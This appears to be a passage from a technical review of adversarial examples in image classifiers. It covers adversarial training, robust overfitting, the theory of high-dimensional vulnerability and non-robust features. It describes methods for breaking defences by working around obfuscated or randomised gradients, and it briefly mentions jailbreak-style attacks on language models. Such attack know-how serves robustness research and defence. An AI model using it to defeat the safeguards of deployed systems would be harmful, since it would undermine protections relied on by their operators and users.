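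The proof also implies that attacks transfer between classifiers. An attacker who has the training images can estimate θ from them, then subtract the estimate from a new image of the positive class or add it to one of the negative class. Nothing in the training data then helps to tell the two classes apart, so the same two perturbations work against every classifier trained on those images, whatever its design.

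The result covers all classifiers but only this kind of data. It assumes two classes, each a single round cloud, with noise that is independent in every dimension and just weak enough that one training image suffices for ordinary classification. In real images, neighbouring pixels are largely redundant, so the d in the theorem isn't simply a photograph's pixel count. Tanay and Griffin's enlarged digits, for example, had more dimensions but no more independent noise. The theorem's assumptions also ensure that a robust classifier exists for moderate ε and can be learned from enough data. Whether this is true of real image problems is an open question.

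A second model in the same paper shows that the number of images needed depends on the data. If every number is +1 or −1, as in a nearly black-and-white image, a classifier can round each number before using it. Rounding removes any change smaller than 1, so one training image is again enough, even under attack. Mądry and colleagues had found something similar in their robust MNIST network, where training had reduced the first layer to three filters that cut off values below a threshold. Schmidt and colleagues built such thresholds into MNIST networks by hand and needed far fewer images to make them robust. On CIFAR-10, thresholds made no significant difference, which suggests that MNIST is a poor guide to robustness on photographs.

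They also trained networks on growing portions of SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. Clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did, as we would expect if robustness were limited by a shortage of data. Some of the missing data may not need labels. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) split robust error into ordinary error and instability under perturbation. A trainer can reduce instability using unlabelled images, because stability only requires the network to give the same answer before and after an attack. However, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof by Chen and colleagues that more data can widen the gap in generalisation between robust and standard models.

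### Robust overfitting

In ordinary deep learning, people usually train for as long as they can, because longer training rarely hurts test performance. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that longer adversarial training can reduce accuracy on attacked test images. Their CIFAR-10 network reached a robust accuracy of 56.8% shortly after the first planned cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight changes. With further training, its loss on attacked training images kept falling, but its robust accuracy on test images dropped to 48.6%. The same thing happened on every dataset they tried.

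| Dataset (ℓ∞ budget) | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (8/255) | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (8/255) | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (8/255) | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet (4/255) | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Robust overfitting had distorted comparisons between training methods. TRADES, a 2019 method widely regarded as a substantial advance, had reported 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Rice and colleagues got 57.7% from plain PGD training with the same network design and the same attack, just by keeping the best version of the network from during training. They concluded that early stopping could match almost all the recent gains over PGD training.

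Neither penalising large weights nor artificially varying the training images worked better than early stopping. Only adding 500,000 extra images, labelled by an ordinary classifier, gave a clear improvement. Combined with early stopping, this raised the robust accuracy of a smaller network from about 53% to 59.8%, which again suggests a shortage of data. Wider networks also reached higher robust accuracy, but at every width it fell again if training continued. *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (Shi, Liu and Cao, 2024) proved that sufficiently large networks can fit their attacked training data almost perfectly and still be robust on new data, under conditions on the data and the budget. The proof constructs such networks but doesn't show that training will produce them.

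### Defences that hid the gradient

Adversarial training took a lot of computation and lowered clean accuracy, so many researchers looked for alternatives. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were presented as resistant to white-box attacks, but without mathematical certificates. Seven relied on gradients that gave an attacker no useful direction. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these completely and the seventh partially. The other two, both forms of adversarial training, held up to their original claims.

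A defence can make gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. One defence, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 became six ones followed by four zeros. A small change in the pixel usually leaves this code unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues ran the network normally but replaced the encoding with a smooth approximation when they computed gradients. With each pixel allowed to change by up to about 8/255, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from a claimed 50% to 0%. A version that added adversarial training fell from 80% to 30%. This was below the 47% they measured for adversarial training alone, because the version's developers had trained it against an attack that the encoding weakened.

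Other defences changed the image at random before classifying it, so that a gradient computed for one random draw was wrong for the next. One randomly resized and padded ImageNet photographs, and its developers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack. An attack that averaged gradients over many draws reduced accuracy to 0%. A third group of defences ran the image through a long chain of computation, in which gradients became close to zero or extremely large.

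Developers can check for signs of these failures. A white-box attacker can do everything an outsider can, so a direct attack should work at least as well as adversarial examples made on another model. Thermometer encoding failed this check in its developers' own results, with 67% accuracy under a transfer attack and 80% under a white-box one. Results are equally suspicious if a single-step attack beats a many-step one, if random sampling succeeds where gradient-based attacks fail, or if an attack that can change the input without limit doesn't reduce accuracy to zero.

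### A recent case

In *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence that needs no adversarial training. It gives the network noisy copies of the image at several resolutions and makes a separate prediction from each of several layers. A rule called CrossMax combines the predictions. It first rescales the scores so that no single layer or class can dominate. Then, for each class, it takes a score that ranks high among the layers but isn't the highest, so an attacker who fools one layer shouldn't be able to decide the outcome.

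The reported robust accuracy was 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The gradients also seemed meaningful. When an attacker started with a blank image and pushed it towards "cat", cat-like shapes appeared, as they do with adversarially trained networks.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) first tested the defense's original evaluation. They retrained the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack. The attack passed only 60% of these tests. They then strengthened PGD in stages, using 100 test images and a budget of 8/255.

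| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, made on a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also averaging gradients over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Also more steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The largest drop on CIFAR-10 came from taking CrossMax out of the gradient computation, which means that much of the apparent robustness had come from CrossMax's effect on the attack's search. Zhang and colleagues could not test the larger models behind the 72% figure because those models were never released. But the result for the public version is clear enough, and it also undermines the argument from cat-like shapes, since it shows that a network can have gradients that make sense to people and still have little robustness.

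They used only techniques that were already known. The first version of their own evaluation had a bug that let perturbations grow to ten times the permitted size. Fort found the bug, and the figures above come from the corrected evaluation. An evaluation can underestimate a defence if the attack exceeds the permitted size, or overestimate it if the attack is too weak.

Evaluation is harder still for language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe robustness to small image perturbations as a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved after a decade, even though the size of the perturbation is limited and the test of success is unambiguous. Attacks that try to get harmful text out of a language model have no such limit, because any text can serve as the input. No formal definition settles which answers are harmful, so researchers often use another language model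 as the judge, which makes mistakes and can itself be attacked. Gradients are also a poor guide because text consists of discrete symbols, and people still find stronger attacks than automated searches do. Companies change their models without notice, which makes results difficult to repeat.

### What a credible claim must show

Because a single working attack defeats a defence, its developers have to show that none exists. Athalye and colleagues therefore ask for a claim that others can try to refute: an accuracy, a norm, a budget and what the attacker knows. The developers should then attack the finished defence with methods designed for it, going around any component that blocks or randomises gradients. An image should count as robust only if every attack on it fails. Averaging the success rates of several attacks, or reporting only the best one, can hide images that a different attack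 would have broken. AutoAttack alone isn't enough to test an unusual design, as the 2024 case shows.

Outsiders also need the code and the trained weights. Zhang and colleagues recommend saving the altered images and using a separate program to check that they stay within the original perturbation budget. This check would have caught their own error.

Anyone comparing large and small networks also has to use the same method to decide when to stop training each one, preferably with images kept out of both training and the final test. The stopping point can matter more than size. Widening Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network raised its robust accuracy by 2.1 points, while Rice and colleagues lost 8.2 points on the same dataset by training for too long.

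## From 2018: whether high dimension makes adversarial examples unavoidable

Schmidt and colleagues attributed the poor robustness of adversarially trained networks to a shortage of data, but their model of the data assumed that a robust classifier exists. In 2018 several groups asked whether, for some kinds of data, no robust classifier exists. Their proofs rely on concentration of measure, a property of many high-dimensional spaces in which nearly every point is close to any large set.

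*A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability* (Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin) introduces the idea with a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions. A classifier can separate the northern half from the southern half perfectly by checking the sign of a point's first coordinate. The squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/n, and the first coordinate has a typical size of 1/√n. In three dimensions this is 0.58, and random points spread over the whole globe. In 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, it is 0.018. Almost every point is then close to the equator, and a step of about 0.018 is typically enough to cross it, although two random points are about 1.41 apart.

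The boundary can have any shape. A theorem called an isoperimetric inequality implies that, of all sets covering half the sphere, a half-sphere has the fewest points near it. In three dimensions, 52.5% of the sphere lies inside a half-sphere or within 0.05 of it. In 3,072 dimensions, at least 98.7% does.

The classifier in this example makes no mistakes. The step across the equator changes the correct answer along with the classifier's output, so it isn't a successful attack under the error-region definition.

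### Two spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a problem in which the correct answer is always known. They drew points from two spheres in 500 dimensions, with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers to tell which sphere a point came from. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones.

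They then attacked it with PGD, rescaling the point to its original length after every step so that it stayed on its sphere. The average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error the attack found was 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the same attack found no errors.

They proved that even a very small error rate forces errors to be close. Suppose a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong. To keep these errors as far as possible from everything else, they would have to form a single cap around a pole. But in high dimensions nearly all points lie near the equator, so a cap that contains even 1% of them must reach almost to the equator. The average distance d to the nearest error is therefore at most about

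d ≈ Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

Here Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations above the mean beyond which a fraction μ of a normal distribution lies. For an error rate of 1% this is 2.33, so in 500 dimensions d is at most about 0.10. Doubling that distance would require an error rate of about 1 in 600,000. At an error rate of 1 in 10 million the limit is 0.23, not far above the 0.18 they measured. They trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million parameters, and the distances they could measure were all close to the limit for the network's error rate.

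Adversarial examples are still avoidable in this problem, because a classifier with no errors has none under the error-region definition. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network that squares its hidden units and adds them up, so its boundary is an ellipsoid with 500 coefficients. This network makes no errors if every coefficient lies between 0.59 and 1. All of them did after training on 50 million points, but most did not after training on one million. The network trained on one million points still made no errors on 20 million random points, because coefficients that were too large offset others that were too small. An attacker can upset this balance by moving a point towards the directions with the wrong coefficients.

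When training continued from a perfect set of coefficients, adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps. This training lowered the average loss but raised the worst-case loss.

*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that solves the two-sphere problem almost perfectly, even under attack, with a modest number of training points. The method uses the distances between points: two random points on the inner sphere are nearly always about 1.41 apart, and two on the outer sphere about 1.84. This result is consistent with the theorem because the method's error rate shrinks exponentially as n grows, so the limit on d does not shrink.

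On real images, the error rate puts a much weaker limit on how far away errors can be. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a set that contained 1% of MNIST digits but was far from the rest. They cut off the extreme end of the direction in which the digits vary most, and the average digit was an ℓ2 distance of 6.59 from that set. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average digit was only 1.3 from an error. The network's error rate therefore does not explain why its errors on MNIST are so close.

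### A bound for images in a cube

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, every image is a point in a cube with sides of length 1. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a bound for any classifier of such images, including a perfect one. Pick a random image from a class to which the classifier assigns no more than half of the cube. The probability that the classifier gets it wrong, or that an attacker can change its answer within an ℓ2 distance of ε, is at least

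1 − U·exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

U is the peak density of the class, where an even spread over the whole cube has a density of 1. (The published theorem has 2π in the exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues identified this as a typing error and took the correct version from the proof.)

The proof has three steps.

1. The regions that the classifier assigns to other classes fill at least half of the cube.
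2. By an isoperimetric inequality for cubes, everything lies within ε of those regions except a volume of at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε). Only images in this leftover volume are safe.
3. The probability that an image of the class lies there is at most U times the volume.

For U = 1 and ε = 1, the safe volume is 0.7%, so at least 99.3% of images are misclassified or open to attack. A step of 1 is small compared with the diagonal of the cube, which is √3,072, or about 55, for images the size of CIFAR-10. But a class with U = 1 consists of random static. With U = 10⁶ and the same ε, the formula gives a large negative number, which guarantees nothing. With U still at 10⁶, a somewhat larger step of 2.2 guarantees that at least 98% of images are misclassified or open to attack.

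The density of a real class probably peaks far above a million. Suppose a class is spread evenly over a box with sides half as long as the cube's. U is then 2 to the power of 3,072, or about 10⁹²⁵, and the bound guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 26, whereas the usual ℓ2 limit for CIFAR-10 is 0.5.

The result is even weaker for ℓ∞ attacks, because the formula stays the same but ε now limits how much each value can change. At the usual budget of 8/255, the formula gives a negative number even for U = 1. Shafahi and colleagues point out that the formula is nearly tight, since some sets in the cube expand almost as slowly as it allows. They also proved a bound for attackers who can change only a few values, but by any amount. With U = 1, about 99% of images are vulnerable to an attacker who can change 130 of the 3,072 values.

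A classifier can avoid these guarantees by outputting "don't know" over most of the cube, but an attacker can then move images into that region and make the classifier useless.

### Dimension or complexity

If U stays the same as the dimension grows, the bound suggests that larger images are easier to attack. Shafahi and colleagues tested this by replacing each MNIST pixel with a block of b × b identical pixels. They proved that the perturbation needed to defeat every possible classifier then grows by exactly the factor b, as does the ℓ2 length of the image. The enlargement therefore makes no fundamental difference, because U rises just fast enough to cancel the effect of the extra dimensions. Tanay and Griffin had reached a similar conclusion with their enlarged digits.

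Ordinary networks nevertheless became more vulnerable on the enlarged digits. Adversarially trained networks behaved as the theory predicted, tolerating about twice the perturbation each time the image's width doubled. The extra dimensions therefore harmed the ordinary networks because of a weakness in their training.

Shafahi and colleagues also compared CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 dimensions, with MNIST digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels, or 3,136 dimensions. Both datasets have ten classes, but networks were far more vulnerable on CIFAR-10, with or without adversarial training. CIFAR-10 photographs vary in many more ways than digits do, so their classes are probably more spread out and have a lower U. Shafahi and colleagues concluded that the complexity of the images affects vulnerability more than the number of pixels does, and that the question in their title has no single answer.

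### What the other theorems assume

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, made no assumption about density in the cube. They assumed that a smooth function g produces each image from d random numbers with a Gaussian distribution, much as an image generator does. If g stretches distances by at most a factor L, and no class takes up more than half of the images, then the share of images whose label changes within a distance η is at least

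1 − √(π/2)·exp(−η²/2L²)

For η = 2L this is 83%. After rescaling, a typical image has a length of about √d, so if L = 1, a perturbation of length 2 changes most answers whether images have length 10 (d = 100) or 100 (d = 10,000). The relevant dimension is d, the number of factors behind the image, and photographing the same scene at a higher resolution doesn't increase it.

Their perturbed image is a possible output of g, so it may really belong to its new class. They also concluded that either small changes fool human vision too, or no smooth generator with many dimensions describes natural images. They proved that two classifiers which disagree on only a small fraction δ of images share adversarial perturbations, though the bound is weaker by 2δ. This is a possible explanation of transfer that doesn't depend on how either classifier works.

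Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, assumed only that the space of inputs is concentrated and that the classifier already makes some errors, for instance on 1% of inputs. In such a space, expanding the error region by a short distance makes it cover half of the space, and expanding it again makes it cover nearly all of it. The result applies to spheres, Gaussian data and any input made up of n independent parts. For inputs with independent parts, an attacker has to change only on the order of √n of them. The pixels of a photograph are far from independent, and the paper left open whether real images form a concentrated space.

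| Result | Assumption about inputs | Definition of success | Covers a perfect classifier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Even spread over two spheres | Error region | No |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Bounded density in a cube or on a sphere | Corrupted instance | Yes |
| Fawzi and colleagues | Smooth function of Gaussian numbers | Prediction change | Yes |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any concentrated space | Error region | No |

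Some of the theorems cover perfect classifiers because they count as adversarial some changes that may alter the true label. The other two don't count such changes, but they leave open the possibility that removing a classifier's errors would also remove its adversarial examples.

### Classes that occupy little space

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) showed in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that if a robust classifier exists, at least one class must have nearly all of its probability in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call such a class localised, to avoid confusion with concentration of measure. Localisation doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two tiny regions can still be next to each other. Pal and colleagues proved that one does exist if the classes are also well separated.

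Requiring an exponentially small volume is less demanding than it sounds. In 3,072 dimensions, shrinking a ball's radius by 1% leaves only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its volume. Any class that stays slightly away from the edge of its region therefore occupies a tiny fraction of that region's volume.

Localisation can also help an attacker. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), like Tanay and Griffin, assumed that real images fill only a thin sheet within the space of possible images. They stressed that the more dimensions this space has beyond those of the sheet, the more directions lead off the sheet to points that a network may get wrong. A robust classifier may therefore exist without ordinary training finding it.

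*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also distinguishes the theorems from practice, describing the sphere result as a warning about geometry that probably doesn't explain adversarial examples in real images by itself.

### The same images at several resolutions

Comparisons between MNIST and ImageNet mix the effects of resolution and content. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues separated the two by shrinking large pictures to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels square, which gives between 12,288 and 480,000 dimensions. They used photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed (VegSeed), photographs of 30 kinds of food (Food-30), and AI-generated images that a network had to trace to one of ten generators (ResynthDB). They trained 192 networks, combining four network designs with ordinary training and three defences (adversarial training, JPEG compression and denoising).

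They first measured how localised the classes are. For each class, they fitted a box around the images, aligned with the directions in which they vary, and calculated λ = −ln(volume)/n, where n is the number of dimensions. A larger λ means a smaller box for the number of dimensions. Fitting the box requires more images than dimensions, so they stopped at 96 × 96 pixels and used flips, rotations, crops and similar changes to make at least 30,000 versions per class. As resolution rose from 32 to 96 pixels, the average λ rose from 0.80 to 2.91 for VegSeed, from 0.82 to 2.27 for Food-30 and from 1.28 to 2.70 for ResynthDB.

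The rise may be partly an artefact. At 96 × 96 there are 27,648 dimensions, almost as many as there are images, and with so few images some directions look narrower than they are. In two of the datasets, the images are also variations on a few hundred originals per class. However, even the lowest value makes the bound of Shafahi and colleagues uninformative. With λ = 0.80, it guarantees nothing unless the attacker can change pixel values by about half their full range on average, which is enough to turn any picture grey.

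Attacks got easier, although the theorems alone would give no reason to expect this from more localised classes. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues ran PGD until the network's answer became wrong and recorded the mean squared change per value that was enough for 90% of the correctly classified images. The following table gives results for the most robust network at each resolution, with the change converted to steps on the 0–255 scale.

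| Dataset | Typical change per value, 64 → 400 pixels | Total ℓ2 length, 64 → 400 pixels | Squared change, targeted ÷ untargeted, 64 → 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.6 → 1.7 steps | 2.9 → 4.6 | 3.82 → 2.25 |
| Food-30 | 4.5 → 1.9 steps | 2.0 → 5.2 | 3.56 → 2.63 |
| ResynthDB | 2.2 → 0.5 steps | 0.9 → 1.3 | 3.46 → 3.90 |

The change per value fell by a factor of 2.4 to 4.7, but the total length of the perturbation rose. "Easier" therefore means only that the change is less visible at each pixel. If the larger images had been simple enlargements, theory would predict the same change per value and a length 6.25 times as great, but the measured lengths grew by a factor of only 1.3 to 2.6. On Food-30, the change per value fell at every increase in resolution for all 16 combinations of network and defence.

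They also proved that a targeted attack should need little extra perturbation in high dimensions. If the target class takes up at least a share V of the cube, an attacker may have to cover an extra distance of about √(ln(1/V)/π) to get near it. For V = 1/1,000, that is about 1.5, whatever the number of dimensions n. If each value changes by a fixed amount, the total length of the perturbation grows with √n, so the extra distance becomes negligible by comparison. The proof relies on the same density assumption that their measurements contradict. In the experiments, the absolute gap between targeted and untargeted attacks shrank on all three datasets. The ratio shrank on two of them, but on ResynthDB it fell to 2.27 at 128 pixels and then rose again. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suspect numerical fluctuations, since the perturbations there are extremely small.

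The experiments don't show whether the trend comes from high-dimensional geometry, from the data or from the networks. One of them used CLIP, an image encoder trained on captioned pictures, and resized every picture to 224 × 224 pixels before encoding it. On Food-30, the squared change per value still fell by a factor of 6.5 between 64 and 400 pixels. The network's input size stayed the same throughout, so a larger input layer can't explain the drop in this case. Possible causes are the attacker's additional pixels, finer detail in the pictures or the resizing itself.

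### Gradients that grow with dimension

Another explanation starts from the network and needs no assumption about density. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues proposed it in 2018, and according to Bastounis and colleagues it extends the linear explanation of 2014 to networks with many layers. The basic idea is visible in a single layer. Designers usually start training with random weights of about 1/√n, which keeps the score at a similar size however many inputs there are. The effect of an attacker who moves all n values by ε in the harmful directions is then about

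ε · n · (1/√n) = ε√n

The same change per value therefore moves the score about seven times as far for ImageNet images at their usual size as for CIFAR-10 images, and the change needed to reverse an answer shrinks as 1/√n. Shafahi and colleagues say the result applies to untrained networks with random weights. Training can reduce this sensitivity, as it did for the adversarially trained networks on enlarged digits. The argument is consistent with the finding that ordinary networks become more vulnerable as pixels are added, even when the theoretical limit stays the same, but it doesn't show how much of the original sensitivity remains after training.

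### Errors in random noise

Gilmer and colleagues noticed that image networks also make mistakes when someone adds strong, visible noise to a picture, and suggested that these mistakes and adversarial examples are related. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2019 that adversarial examples are a natural consequence of errors in noise. A flat boundary at an ℓ2 distance d from the image shows how the two are connected. If the noise adds a random Gaussian amount with standard deviation σ to every value, its effect in the one direction that leads straight to the boundary also has a standard deviation of σ. A network that misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies must then have its boundary at

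d = σ·Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, d is 0.23, less than half of the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. Moving the boundary out to 0.5 would require reducing the error rate in noise to about 1 in 3.5 million. On this view, a network that still makes occasional mistakes in noise almost certainly has adversarial examples, and a defence that really moves the boundary away should also reduce errors in noise.

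The noise in this calculation is much larger than the attack, with a total length of about 5.5, or 24 times the distance to the boundary. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, found that noise closer in length to an attack rarely causes errors. They trained networks to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and found adversarial examples for about 90% of the test images. For each of these images, they drew 2,000 random perturbations, up to a set multiple of the length of the smallest successful attack. When the limit was twice that length, at least one of the 2,000 caused an error for 0.17% of the images. The share was 2.6% at five times the length and 41% at ten times. For an ImageNet network, it was only 2.5% at ten times.

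As in the linear classifier of 2014, the effects of random changes mostly cancel. Sutton and colleagues proved that, for a point at a fixed distance from a flat boundary, the chance that a random change causes an error falls exponentially with the number of dimensions. Their CIFAR-10 networks made more of these errors than a flat boundary would produce. With 2,000 random changes per image, each ten times as long as the attack's, a flat boundary should produce errors on fewer than one image in 10,000, but the networks made errors on 41% of images. Either the boundaries curve around the images, or some errors were closer than the ones the attack found.

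Sutton and colleagues also added noise during training on CIFAR-10. Even large amounts did not significantly reduce the networks' susceptibility to attack, and accuracy on clean images dropped sharply.

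## From 2019: predictive features that people ignore

The 2018 theorems concern where a classifier's errors lie, regardless of what evidence it uses. Another explanation starts with that evidence. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a problem in which the most accurate classifier is necessarily vulnerable, however much data it learns from.

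### Adding up weak evidence

Each input in this problem belongs to class y = +1 or y = −1 and has one strong feature and d weak ones. The strong feature equals y with probability p, say 95%, and −y otherwise. Each weak feature is a random number with mean η·y and variance 1, where η = 3/√d.

With d = 10,000, η is 0.03. A single weak feature is almost worthless, because its sign matches the class only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03·y and a standard deviation of 1/√10,000, or 0.01. Its sign is wrong only when it falls more than three standard deviations from its mean, so a classifier that uses this sign is right 99.9% of the time.

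An attacker who can change every number by up to 0.06 can shift all the weak features against the correct class. Their average then has a mean of −0.03·y, and the classifier is wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 can't change its sign.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after a shift of 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% |
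| Strong feature only | 95% | 95% |

No classifier can have both advantages. After the attack, an input of class +1 usually has a strong feature of +1 and weak features typical of class −1. The same combination occurs without an attack when an input of class −1 has the wrong strong feature. Such inputs are rare, but a classifier with a very low error rate must still output −1 for most of them, so it will also wrongly output −1 for the attacked inputs. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with a clean error rate of δ has a robust accuracy of at most δ·p/(1 − p), which is 19δ for p = 95%. A clean accuracy of 99% limits robust accuracy to 19%, and one of 96% limits it to 76%.

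The linear classifier of 2014 was vulnerable for the same reason, since it also added up thousands of small pieces of evidence. In this problem, though, the weak evidence does predict the label, so any training method that maximises clean accuracy will use it. Unlike in the problem that Schmidt and colleagues modelled, more data would not help.

### What robustness costs in practice

On real images, adversarial training can raise or lower clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues found that it raised accuracy when they had few training images, especially on MNIST, probably because the attacked images added useful variety. When they trained on the full datasets, it reduced clean accuracy, and the drop grew with the perturbation budget.

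*VanillaBench*, published in July 2026, compares the clean accuracy of 186 robust networks on RobustBench with that of ordinarily trained ones. The fairest comparison covers the 90 robust networks for which there is a published accuracy for an ordinarily trained network of exactly the same design.

| Benchmark and budget | Robust networks | Average loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 9 | 4.0 points |
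| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 41 | 7.9 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 10 | 14.0 points |

The true loss of accuracy may be larger, because some of the robust networks had extra training data and the ImageNet comparison uses ordinary networks trained with an older recipe. But the weak-feature model can't account for the whole loss, because Mądry and colleagues recovered some clean accuracy by widening an adversarially trained network. One robust ImageNet network was 0.4 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart.

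The trade-off between accuracy and robustness isn't mathematically necessary for all data either. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes a problem for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists. On this problem, ordinary training produces an accurate classifier that isn't robust, and only adversarial training produces the one that is both.

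### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues' main claim is that real image datasets contain patterns that, like the weak features, predict the label but mean nothing to people. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any predictive pattern, and an attacker can then reverse the fragile ones.

They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. The definitions below are for two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1.

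- A feature is useful if E[y·f(x)] is positive, which means that f tends to have the same sign as the label.
- It is robust if E[min_δ y·f(x + δ)] is also positive, where the minimum covers every perturbation δ within the budget.
- A useful feature is non-robust if this second average is negative, so that an attacker can turn it into evidence for the wrong class.

In the worked example, the scaled average of the weak features has a usefulness of 0.95, which the attack reduces to −0.95. The attack reduces the strong feature's usefulness from 0.90 to 0.84. An ordinary loss depends only on usefulness without the attack, so training favours the average.

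Ilyas and colleagues also analysed two classes that form Gaussian clouds. The best classifier weights each direction by the class centres' distance from zero divided by the variance. Suppose the centres lie at ±1 in one direction, with a standard deviation of 1, and at ±0.1 in another, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The second direction identifies the class almost perfectly, because each centre is five standard deviations from zero. The classifier gives it 250 times the weight of the first, which puts the boundary about 0.1 from each centre, although the centres are about 2 apart.

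The tilted boundary in this example is correct, since it raises accuracy from 84% to nearly 100%. Tanay and Griffin had attributed such tilts to overfitting. Adversarial training changes the classifier as if every direction had more variance, so it relies less on the narrow directions.

### A dataset filtered through a robust network

Ilyas and colleagues built new training sets from CIFAR-10 to test whether real images contain both kinds of feature. In the first, they tried to keep only the robust features.

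1. Train a network adversarially with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.
2. Take a training image x and record the activations in the network's last hidden layer, from which it computes the logits.
3. Start from a different training image, picked at random, and adjust its pixels by gradient descent until it produces nearly the same activations as x.
4. Give the result the label of x, and repeat for the whole training set.
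5. Train a new network on these images in the ordinary way, without attacks.

The adjusted image should contain whatever the robust network uses to recognise x. The starting image's own features are unrelated to the new label, so they shouldn't help the new network. For comparison, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in the first step. They tested every network on the original test images.

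| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, images filtered through the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, images filtered through the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images gave an ordinarily trained network some robustness, though much less than adversarial training did. The images in the last row mostly look like the random images they started from, so their labels seem wrong to a person. A network trained on them still classified 87.7% of real test images correctly.

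### Learning from the attacker's labels

For their second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed the link between the label and anything a person can see.

1. Train a network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way.
2. For each training image, choose a target class.
3. Use 100 steps of PGD, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, to make the network assign the image to the target class.
4. Replace the image's correct label with the target.
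5. Train a new network on the altered images and their new labels, again in the ordinary way.
6. Test the new network on unaltered test images with their correct labels.

A photograph of a cat may become a training example for "truck", although it still looks like a cat. One version used random targets, so cat pictures were spread over all ten labels and a cat's visible shape did not help predict its label. In the other version, the target was always the next class in the list, so every cat was labelled "deer". A network that learned to recognise cats by their shape would call every real cat a deer.

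| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, ImageNet animals in 9 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% and 11%. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones.

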